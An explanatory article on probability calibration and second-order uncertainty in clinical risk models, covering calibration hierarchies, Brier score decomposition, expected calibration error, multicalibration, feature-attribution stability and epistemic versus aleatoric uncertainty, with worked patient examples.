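# Probability calibration and second-order uncertainty in predictive models and their explanations

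## What a predicted probability claims, and what can be uncertain about it

Many predictive models answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain or a 10% risk of heart disease. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the frequency of the outcomes. Among all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk, one in ten turns out to have heart disease. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the probability itself. A 10% risk may be based on thousands of similar patients or on a couple of dozen, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

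Both matter in medicine because doctors act on predicted probabilities. General practitioners in the UK use a model called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which helps them advise on lifestyle and decide whether to prescribe statins. Researchers publish thousands of clinical prediction models every year. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most of them give a single estimate with no indication of how uncertain it is.

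### How a model arrives at a probability

Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a weight learned from past patients, then adds the results and a constant to get a score *z*. It then computes 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about −2.2 gives 10%.

Other kinds of model produce probabilities in other ways. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five techniques on 6,087 patients whose leg symptoms raised suspicion of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. Two were versions of logistic regression. The third, a random forest, consisted of 1,000 decision trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data, and its probability was the share of trees that predicted a clot. The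 fourth, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that best separates patients with clots from patients without. It doesn't produce a probability, so the software fits a regression to its output to get one. The fifth, a neural network, passed the measurements through a layer of simple connected units and then, like logistic regression, used an S-shaped function to produce the probability.

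A random forest's share of tree votes and logistic regression's weighted sum, squeezed between 0 and 1, are different quantities, and neither is guaranteed to match how often clots occur. All five models used the same six predictors and ranked the patients about equally well. Yet one patient's estimated risk was 36% from plain logistic regression, 37% from the neural network and 3% from the random forest. For another patient, the five estimates ranged from 0% to 10%, falling on both sides of the 2% threshold that doctors commonly use for this diagnosis.

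### Ranking patients and getting their risks right

Researchers usually judge a model by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients with the outcome above patients without it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The five thrombosis models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84.

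The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every risk predicted by a calibrated model therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, even though patients with a 40% risk are now given a prediction of 20%. Conversely, in a population where 10% of people have a disease, a model that predicts 10% for everyone is calibrated but gives no way to rank people by risk.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of two million UK patients that tested two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

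Miscalibration has ordinary causes. A model trained at a university hospital where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk at a regional hospital where the disease is rarer. A very flexible model fitted to too few patients picks up noise, which makes its high risk estimates too high and its low ones too low. Developers often don't check calibration, or at least don't report it. *Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (Liu, Arena and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 AI models of cardiovascular risk and found no adequate assessment of calibration for 59 of them.

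### Two patients at 10%

Suppose a calibrated model predicts a 10% risk for each of two patients, A and B, and doctors offer treatment to anyone whose risk is 10% or more. A's estimate is based on little evidence, and A's true risk could plausibly be from about 1% to 26%. There is plenty of evidence for B's estimate, which narrows the plausible range to about 9% to 11%.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to write this down. It is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that shows how credible each possible value of a probability is. Two parameters, *a* and *b*, fix its shape: the height of the curve at *p* is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), and its average is a/(a+b). The parameters behave much like counts of past cases. Beta(2,18) is roughly the position of someone who has seen 20 similar patients, 2 with the outcome and 18 without. Beta(200,1800) is the position of someone who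 has seen 2,000, with the outcome in 200. (The exact match with counts depends on what one believed beforehand.)

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over the true risk | Beta(2,18) | Beta(200,1800) |
| Average, which is the predicted risk | 10% | 10% |
| Middle 95% of the distribution | about 1% to 26% | about 9% to 11% |
| Share of the distribution above 10% | 42% | 49% |

A distribution over the possible values of a probability is called a second-order distribution. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the Beta distribution as its example for yes-or-no outcomes. In practice, nobody has 20 identical patients to count, so a common substitute is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new training set at random from the old one, refits the model and records its prediction for the same patient. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021),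 in *Second opinion needed*, did this 1,000 times with a public heart disease dataset. Two patients with average predicted risks of 55% and 65% had standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points, so the second patient's predicted risk varied about twice as much across refits. Bayesian methods and ensembles of models also produce second-order distributions.

The fourth row of the table follows a suggestion by Riley and colleagues to calculate how much of a patient's distribution falls on each side of the treatment threshold. The result is a little surprising, since B looks like the closer call. It is closer in the sense that B's true risk is almost certainly very near the threshold, whereas A's could be well above or below it. Whether a doctor should treat A and B differently is a separate, mathematical question.

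A and B differ in epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true probability and which more data or a better model could reduce. Both have aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the true probability is known. If B's risk is 10%, about 10 in every 100 patients like B will have the outcome, but observing more such patients, however many, won't tell us whether B is one of the 10.

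Score the outcome as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. With an average probability of 0.1, its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both patients. This variance is the sum of an aleatoric part, the average of *p*(1−*p*), and an epistemic part, the variance of *p* itself. The epistemic part is 0.0043 for A, about 5% of the total, and 0.000045 for B, about 0.05%. So even for A, most of the uncertainty about the outcome is due to chance. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the second-order distribution. A known flaw of this definition, described by Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is that a completely flat distribution does not have the largest variance, even though it is the natural way to represent knowing nothing.

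Hüllermeier and Waegeman also show how easily the distinction is lost. If one coin is known to be fair and another could have any bias, averaging over what is known about each gives a one-half chance of heads for both. Similarly, patients A and B both have a predicted risk of 10%. A calibration check cannot distinguish A from B either, because it groups all patients with a predicted risk of 10% and counts outcomes across the group. For this reason, *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, treats calibrated probabilities as first-order uncertainty and lists uncertainty about those probabilities as something else a model could predict.

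How much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic depends on the model's inputs. Suppose B's 10% comes from age and blood pressure, and a new blood marker splits the 2,000 comparable patients into two groups. The one in five who carry the marker have a risk of 42%, and the others have a risk of 2%. The average is still 10%. A test can now reveal some of what looked like chance, but the 42% figure is based on only 400 patients. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit.

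### Explaining a prediction by changing its inputs

A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 10% may ask where it came from. Feature attribution is one way to explain it, by giving each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to the prediction. LIME and SHAP are among the most widely used methods, and both work by perturbation. They replace or blank out some of the inputs, run the model again and record how the prediction changes.

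Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a model that predicts flu. In the explanation, the patient's sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To get such weights, LIME makes many copies of the patient's record, switches off a random subset of the entries in each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model *g* by minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where *f* is the original model, *z* runs over the copies and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original record. A cap on the number of features keeps the explanation short. The linear model only has to be accurate near this one patient. If the original model is highly non-linear even there, no linear model will describe it faithfully, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

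*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. For example, a model with two features, age and smoking, might predict a 10% risk for a patient. With neither feature known, the best available estimate is the average prediction over all patients, say 4%. With only age known the estimate is 6%, with only smoking known it is 5%, and with both it is 10%. Smoking's share of the 6-point rise depends on which feature is added first, so the Shapley value averages over the orders.

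| Order | Age adds | Smoking adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then smoking | 6 − 4 = 2 points | 10 − 6 = 4 points |
| Smoking, then age | 10 − 5 = 5 points | 5 − 4 = 1 point |
| Average | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |

The attributions add up exactly: 4 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 10. For a model with *M* features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where *S* runs over all subsets of the other features, |S| is the number of features in *S*, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive kind satisfies three reasonable conditions together. The attributions must sum to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

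The proof assumes some way of computing v(S), but most models cannot run with missing inputs. The software therefore fills them in, often with values from other patients as if the features were independent of one another. The model may then score patients who could not exist, such as a pregnant eighty-year-old. Twenty features also have more than a million subsets, so the software often uses only a sample of them.

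Neither method reflects second-order uncertainty. Shapley values divide the difference between the 10% prediction and the baseline among the features, however uncertain the 10% is. Suppose that refitting the model on fresh data moved A's prediction to 16%, well inside A's range, and left the baseline at 4%. A's Shapley values would then sum to 12 points instead of 6. For B, a refit would rarely change the sum by much more than a point.

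### Stability and robustness

That example concerns stability, which is how little a prediction or explanation changes when someone refits the model or reruns the explanation procedure. Robustness is how little it changes when the input changes slightly.

For clinical models, the main question about stability is whether a different sample of the same size from the same population would have led to different predictions, and often it would. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, found considerable instability in estimated risks, which showed up as miscalibration when they applied the models to new data.

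Explanations can be unstable even when the model and the patient stay the same. LIME draws a new random set of altered copies at every run, which is why *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. Ribeiro and colleagues had described it as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the closeness weights. The weights limit the influence of far-off copies, but two random draws still differ. Using more copies would make the explanations more stable but take more computing time.

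Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed measuring an explanation's robustness by searching close to an input for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the change in the input. In one test, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person can barely see the difference. The network gave the right breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, yet the maps of which pixels mattered were strikingly different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be robust when the model isn't. Perhaps it needn't be for debugging, since the engineer wants to see the model's quirks, but someone who hopes to learn about a disease from the explanation needs it to stay stable when the input changes slightly.

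Authors often use "robustness" and "stability" interchangeably, as *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) notes, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* writes "robustness (or stability)". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review that drew on 362 works proposing ways to evaluate explanations, found the usage so inconsistent that it adopted other terms. It uses "continuity" for whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and "consistency" for whether repeated runs on the same input do. It does not require separately trained models to give the same explanation, because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. That is reasonable if an explanation describes only one model. But a doctor who reads "smoking: 2.5 points" as a fact about the patient has reason to care whether refitting the model would change the 2.5 to 5.

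The evidence comes from mathematical proofs, benchmark experiments on standard datasets, experiments on explanations, resampling studies of clinical models, observation of models in hospitals, and experiments with clinicians and patients. A proof holds wherever its assumptions do, but it does not establish how often real hospitals meet them. Findings from observing a model in one hospital may not apply to others.

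## What mathematics shows about calibration

Let h(X) be the probability that a model gives to a patient with measurements X, and let Y be 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that it gives. The left side is the frequency of the outcome among all patients whose prediction is p.

A constant forecast of the overall frequency, like the earlier 10% for everyone, is perfectly calibrated because the patients with that prediction are the whole population. As Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a forecast that gives every patient's true risk is also perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not distinguish the two forecasts. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared 21 models on real datasets and found that the constant forecast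 had the best average rank on a measure of calibration alone.

Calibration is still useful because a doctor can take calibrated predictions at face value. Suppose treating a healthy patient does harm *a* and failing to treat a sick one does harm *b*. In a group with risk *p*, the average harm per patient is (1−*p*)*a* with treatment and *pb* without it, so treatment is better when *p* is above *a*/(*a*+*b*). *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2015) proves that a doctor who sees only a calibrated model's predictions should use the same threshold as one who knows the true risks. Conversely, if taking the predictions at face value is the best policy in every decision problem, the model is calibrated.

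### Four levels of calibration

Clinical statisticians use looser and stricter definitions of calibration. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four levels, each of which implies the ones below it.

Mean calibration, the lowest, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall frequency of the outcome. Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be neither too extreme nor too moderate. To check it, researchers convert each predicted risk to log-odds, L = log(p/(1−p)), and fit a logistic regression to the outcomes of new patients:

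log-odds of the outcome = α + βL

The fitted β is the calibration slope, and it should be 1. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low, as happens with overfitting. To estimate the calibration intercept, researchers fix β at 1 and fit only α, which should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk on average.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and then applied to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept there was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. The intercept means the real odds were roughly 0.35 times the predicted odds (e^−1.04), which turns a predicted 50% into about 26%. The slope means that where the model gave one patient nine times the odds of another, the real ratio was closer to four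 (9^0.63).

Moderate calibration is the condition P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p. This is what most people mean by "calibration", and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses the word in the same sense. Researchers check it by plotting a smooth curve of observed frequency against predicted risk, which can reveal errors that the calibration intercept and slope miss. Logistic regression, fitted in the standard way, always has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own training data, even if the model has the wrong form. In a simulation with 10,000 patients, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues made the risk depend on the logarithm of a biomarker but gave the model the raw value. The curve showed that the model was miscalibrated even though its calibration intercept and slope were perfect.

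Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of predictor values. Another simulation in the article had four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 combinations. The model had the correct form, but with 10,000 patients for fitting and another 10,000 for checking, the observed frequencies were still scattered around the predictions. They matched when each group had 10 million patients. The article calls strong calibration utopian and recommends aiming for moderate calibration, checked on at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without.

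The argument for stopping at moderate calibration is that it's enough to prevent harm, in a specific sense. Let t be the treatment threshold. A measure called net benefit counts +1 for each patient who needed treatment and got it and −t/(1−t) for each who got it unnecessarily, then divides by the number of patients. At t = 20%, one needed treatment is worth four unnecessary ones. In a group whose risk really is p, treatment adds

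p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t)

per patient, which is positive if p is above t and negative if it is below. A doctor who treats the patients with predictions of at least t therefore gets every positive term and no negative one. That is at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. Weak calibration offers no such guarantee. Strong calibration would do better still, since it separates patients who share a prediction but not a risk.

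### Splitting the Brier score

Since the constant forecast is calibrated, a measure of overall quality has to reward something else as well. Proper scoring rules do this. They are penalties for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score, the squared difference between prediction and outcome, is one. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

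q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q),

which is lowest at p = q. The plain difference |Y − p| isn't proper. With q = 0.4 its expected value is 0.4 + 0.2p, so a forecaster would do best to say 0.

Now group the patients by prediction. Group *k* holds a share wₖ of them, all with the prediction pₖ, and the outcome occurs in a fraction oₖ. By the same algebra, the group's average score is (pₖ−oₖ)² + oₖ(1−oₖ). Let ō be the frequency among all patients. The total variance of the outcome, ō(1−ō), equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between groups, Σwₖ(oₖ−ō)². Substituting gives

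Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ−oₖ)² − Σwₖ(oₖ−ō)² + ō(1−ō).

The terms are known as reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution increases as the groups' frequencies differ more from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends on the population, not the model.

Take 100 patients in two groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
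| Patients | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted risk | 20% | 60% |
| Patients with the outcome | 15 | 25 |
| Observed frequency | 30% | 50% |

Both predictions are off by 10 points, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Both frequencies are 10 points from the overall 40%, so resolution is also 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.24. Predicting 40% for everyone would also score 0.24. The model ranks patients better than chance, with an AUC of 0.60, but its miscalibration raises the Brier score by as much as its resolution lowers it. Changing the predictions to 30% and 50% would lower the score to 0.23.

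The two forecasts have equal Brier scores but can differ in how useful they are to a particular doctor. At a treatment threshold of 40%, following the model has a net benefit of 0.083, while treating everyone or no one has a net benefit of 0. At a threshold of 25%, following the model is worse than treating everyone, with a net benefit of 0.167 against 0.20, because group 1 goes untreated. Its predicted risk is 20%, but its real risk is 30%.

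### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure of calibration on its own is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the average of |P(Y = 1 | h(X)) − h(X)| over patients. For the 100 patients it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Most models, however, give almost every patient a different prediction, so there are no groups to count. Researchers therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and compute

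ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |observed frequency in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of patients in bin *m* and N is the total.

The ECE depends on the width of the bins. If they are wide, errors in opposite directions cancel. With all 100 patients in a single bin, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 40%, so the ECE is 0. If the bins are narrow, chance inflates the ECE, because the absolute value counts a random deviation in either direction as error. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model is tested on a bin of patients who all have a 20% risk, the observed frequency will differ from 20% by an average of about 0.5 points with 5,000 patients in the bin, 4.5 points with 50, and nearly 10 points with 10. A small dataset or a large number of bins can therefore make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

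Narrowing the bins as the data grow solves both problems if the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction. *Can we trust our models?* proves that binned ECE then converges to the true value. Without an assumption of this kind, no method works. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, make this precise for the squared version of ECE. If a model's predictions fill some interval around a value c, then for any estimation method and any sample size, the average estimate can be wrong by as much as c(1−c)/2, depending on the population. Around c = 0.5 this is 0.125, half the squared ECE of a model that predicts about 50% for patients whose outcomes are all certain.

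A tiny change in predictions can also cause a large change in ECE. Gopalan and Hu describe a population in which half the cases never have the outcome and half always do. Predicting 50% for every case gives an ECE of 0. Predicting 49.9% for the first half and 50.1% for the second is slightly more accurate, but raises the ECE to 0.499. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the binned ECE stays at 0. With an even number, a boundary at 50% separates them and the binned ECE is 0.499.

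### Alternatives to binned ECE

Several newer measures multiply each patient's error, Y − h(X), by a weight that depends on the prediction, then average over the patients, using the weights that make the average as large as possible. If the weights can be anything from −1 to 1, the result is ECE, because the average is largest when the weight is +1 wherever the model underestimates risk and −1 wherever it overestimates it. Smooth calibration error allows only weights that change gradually with the prediction. These weights can hardly differ between predictions of 49.9% and 50.1%, so the smooth calibration error in Gopalan and Hu's example is about 0.0005.

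Kernel calibration errors multiply the prediction errors of each pair of patients and give more weight to pairs with similar predictions. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) evaluates such measures against how far a model's predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Smooth calibration error tracks this distance. Kernel calibration error also tracks it with one common weighting, the Laplace kernel, but not with another, the Gaussian kernel.

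Chatterjee and Barber's own method sorts patients by predicted risk, multiplies each one's error by the next one's and averages the products, so it needs no bins or kernel. In a calibrated model, the products average out to zero. If the model underestimates risk over some range, neighbouring errors there tend to have the same sign, and the average rises. The average's expected value never exceeds the squared ECE and is at most (V+1)/n below it, where n is the number of patients and V is the total amount by which the gap between frequency and prediction rises and falls across the range of predictions.

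But a metric that ignores tiny shifts in the predictions can miss errors that lead to bad decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 75% have the outcome and a model that predicts 75% for everyone. Lowering the prediction to 74.9% for those who will have the outcome and raising it to 75.1% for those who won't keeps the model very close to a calibrated one, so its smooth error is tiny. But a doctor who treats patients above a threshold of 75% would then treat only those who won't have the outcome.

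Their remedy, Cutoff Calibration Error, adds up the errors within a range of predictions, such as everything above 75%, divides by the total number of patients, and takes the value for the worst range. (Gao and colleagues had defined nearly the same quantity in 2015.) It is about 0.19 in the 75% example and 0.05 for the 100 patients in the table. If it is small, no other cutoff on the same predictions would do much better than the doctor's own threshold. It can also be estimated for any population, but the proven margin of error at 95% confidence is wide, about 22/√n for n patients, or 0.22 for 10,000. The actual estimation error is probably much smaller, but the proof alone isn't enough to certify a model on a dataset of ordinary size.

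Proper scoring rules offer another way to measure calibration. Correcting the predictions in the table lowered the Brier score by 0.01, which is exactly the reliability term. For every proper scoring rule, the calibration error is the improvement that the best possible correction of the predictions would bring. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ordinary ECE. The method fits a correction on four fifths of the data, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. An imperfect correction gives only part of the improvement, so the estimate is too low on average.

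The method was tested on the predictions of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers, with outcomes simulated so that the true error was known. Versions of the method overestimated ECE in 13% to 34% of runs, while most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data did so in 69% to 98%. The median estimate was 84% of the true value for ECE, but only 37% for its squared counterpart. Binning with 15 bins holding equal numbers of cases was about as accurate for ordinary ECE as the method's default version. The test sets had at least 915 cases, so this result offers little reassurance about binning with only 200 patients.

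### Why one patient's probability cannot be verified

Every measure so far averages over patients. Gao and colleagues proved that data usually can't show whether a prediction of 10% is right for an individual patient.

A model can predict a 10% risk for everyone in two different populations. In the first, every patient has a 10% risk. In the second, a randomly chosen tenth of the possible combinations of measurements make the outcome certain, and the rest rule it out. The model's predictions for the second population are wrong by 10 points for nine patients in ten and by 90 points for the tenth, an average of 18 points. Samples from the two populations look the same if every patient has different measurements, because about a tenth of the patients in each have the outcome, in no discernible pattern. Telling the populations apart would take a pair of patients with identical measurements, because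 the outcomes of such a pair always agree in the second population.

Matching pairs are rare when there are many possible combinations. A sample of n patients contains about n²/2 pairs, so if no combination makes up more than 1/(10n²) of the population, the chance that any pair matches is at most about 5%. By the theorem, no test can then accept correct probabilities more than two thirds of the time and also accept badly wrong ones less than one third of the time. For a prediction of 10%, "badly wrong" means an average error above 5 points. With 1,000 patients, the condition is that no more than one person in 10 million has any given combination, which a handful of precise laboratory values would satisfy. The condition fails for the 81 combinations in the simulation by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, which is why 10 million patients were enough there.

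A model can be well calibrated even when its individual probabilities are inaccurate. Gao and colleagues generated artificial documents whose true topic probabilities they could compute, and trained a logistic regression to predict the topic. The model's individual probabilities were far from the true ones, but it was almost perfectly calibrated.

One way around the theorem is to assume that similar patients have similar risks, so that near matches can stand in for exact ones. This is often plausible for something like blood pressure, but the assumption comes from medical knowledge, not from the data. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) mentions this option and proposes another, in which the forecaster draws the stated probability partly at random. Identical patients would then get different figures, which would be hard to defend in a clinic. Second-order calibration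 is possible for tasks where several independent labels can be collected for the same case, but whether a patient has a heart attack within ten years can be observed only once.

### Calibration in many subgroups at once

Subgroups offer a compromise between the whole population and the single patient. A model can be calibrated overall even though its 10% means 5% for men and 15% for women. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring

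P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p, X in G) = p

for every group G in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so a 70-year-old woman with diabetes may count among women, people over 65 and people with diabetes. The constant forecast now fails unless the outcome is equally common in every group.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea and proved that it is achievable for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a model only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. A simple procedure achieves it by finding a group and a prediction level where the average prediction differs from the average outcome, shifting those predictions by the gap, and repeating. Correcting a gap of g for a share s of the patients lowers the expected Brier score by s × g². Since the score can't go below zero, the procedure must eventually run out of sizeable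 gaps, even though correcting one group may disturb another.

Someone still has to choose the groups. Finer groups bring the guarantee closer to the individual but contain fewer patients. Estimating a frequency of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point requires 0.09/0.01² = 900 patients. If a group is 2% of the population and a tenth of its members have predictions near 10%, finding 900 such members requires a dataset of 450,000 patients.

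Proofs from 2026 show that some of this need for data is unavoidable. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that reducing the error to ε can require at least about (1/ε)^(k+2) cases, where k is a whole number that depends on the kind of quantity the model predicts. Even for k = 1, halving the error can take about eight times as much data. The difficulty does not require a huge number of groups, since the number in the construction used by *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) grows only as the fourth power of log(1/ε). Both results concern worst cases designed for the proofs, and real patient data may be easier.

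## What mathematics shows about second-order uncertainty

Patients A and B both have a predicted risk of 10%, but A's true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, while B's is between about 9% and 11%. If a doctor has to decide now, on the evidence available, whether to treat them, this difference should not affect the decision.

Let *a* again be the harm of treating a healthy patient and *b* the harm of failing to treat a sick one. The doctor doesn't know the true risk *p* and so has to average the expected harm of each option over the second-order distribution of *p*:

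treat: E[(1−p)a] = (1 − E[p])a

don't treat: E[pb] = E[p]b

The expected harms depend only on the average, E[p], because both harms are linear in *p*. The average is 10% for both patients, so the best choice for A is also the best choice for B.

### Are probabilities of probabilities idle?

Results like this support an old objection that second-order probabilities are unnecessary. *Higher Order Probabilities* argues that ordinary joint probabilities (probabilities for combinations of events) can always replace them. Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, similarly argues that classical models already distinguish probabilities we are sure of from those we are not, without special notation.

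Suppose the doctor learns that another patient with exactly the same unknown risk as A has had the outcome. The probability for A then rises from 10% to 14.3%. For B, the equivalent news raises it only to 10.04%. In general, the new probability is E[p²]/E[p], which for a given mean increases with the spread of *p*. These are ordinary probabilities of outcomes, so the information about spread can be expressed without second-order notation, but it still affects predictions.

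Other objections concern what a second-order probability could mean. *Ignorance, Probability, and Rational Choice* follows the statisticians Savage and de Finetti in arguing that contradictions arise if people treat their own degrees of belief as claims that can be true or false. Another objection is infinite regress, since a probability of a probability seems to require a third probability about the second. *Measuring Uncertainty* avoids the regress by treating the first-order probability as an objective chance and the second-order probability as a degree of belief about it. This reading suits clinical models, where the first-order probability is the frequency of the outcome among people with the same measurements, and the second-order probability describes how much anyone knows about that frequency.

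The spread matters when the doctor has more than two options or more than one patient. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the treatment threshold is 10%, and choosing now carries an expected harm of 0.9 for either patient. If a further test would reveal the patient's true risk before the doctor chooses, the expected harm would be the average of whichever is smaller, 1−p or 9p.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
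|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if the doctor acts now | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected harm if a test first reveals the true risk | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Average number of outcomes among 100 patients who share the same unknown risk | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Chance of more than 15 outcomes | 20% | 4% |

The test prevents 0.26 of harm for A and 0.03 for B. If its side effects or the delay cause 0.1 of harm, the doctor should order it for A but not for B. The same calculation applies to deferring to a specialist who would recognise the true risk. A real test or specialist gives only partial information about the true risk, so these figures are upper limits on what better knowledge of it is worth.

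The last three rows of the table concern decisions that share the same error. If a hospital has 100 patients like A and their predictions all rest on the same 20 past cases, the predictions will all be too high or too low together. If the hospital keeps 15 beds for these patients, it will run short one time in five. For 100 patients like B, the variation comes almost entirely from chance in the 100 separate cases.

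### Distributions and sets

A second-order distribution is one way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Another is a credal set, which contains the probabilities that remain possible but no information about how plausible each one is. A's credal set might be everything from 1% to 26%. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024) calls a learner that uses credal sets a Levi agent, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended making decisions with them.

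The main argument for credal sets is that distributions represent ignorance badly. Someone who knows nothing about a risk *p* might spread belief evenly from 0% to 100%. But if two patients share this risk, the chance that both have the outcome is *p*², and an even spread over *p* implies a 50% chance that *p*² is below 25%. That is a definite opinion about *p*², which the person also knows nothing about. The set of all values from 0% to 100% avoids this, because squaring every value in it gives the same set.

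The argument that only the average matters does not apply to a credal set, because a credal set has no average. Suppose *a* = 12 and *b* = 88, which makes the threshold 12%. A doctor who uses the 10% average treats neither patient. A doctor who wants to limit the worst case compares the largest expected harm of each option. For A, the largest expected harm is 11.9 with treatment and 22.9 without, so this doctor treats A. For B, it is 10.9 with treatment and 9.7 without, so the doctor does not treat B.

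This rule depends heavily on the upper end of A's range, which is hard to estimate with little evidence. If the range stopped at 13% instead of 26%, the doctor would not treat A. The rule also leads the doctor to treat people merely because little is known about patients like them, which is reasonable for a harmless drug but less so for surgery.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

Researchers often divide uncertainty using entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is

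H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

It is 1 bit at 50%, when the outcome is least predictable, and 0 when the outcome is certain. Sale, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard decomposition:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + (H(E[p]) − E[H(p)])

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part, known as mutual information. It is how much learning *p* would reduce the entropy of the outcome on average. A and B each have a total of 0.469 bits. The epistemic part is 0.033 bits for A, or 7%, and 0.0004 bits for B, or 0.08%. These percentages are close to the 5% and 0.05% from the variances.

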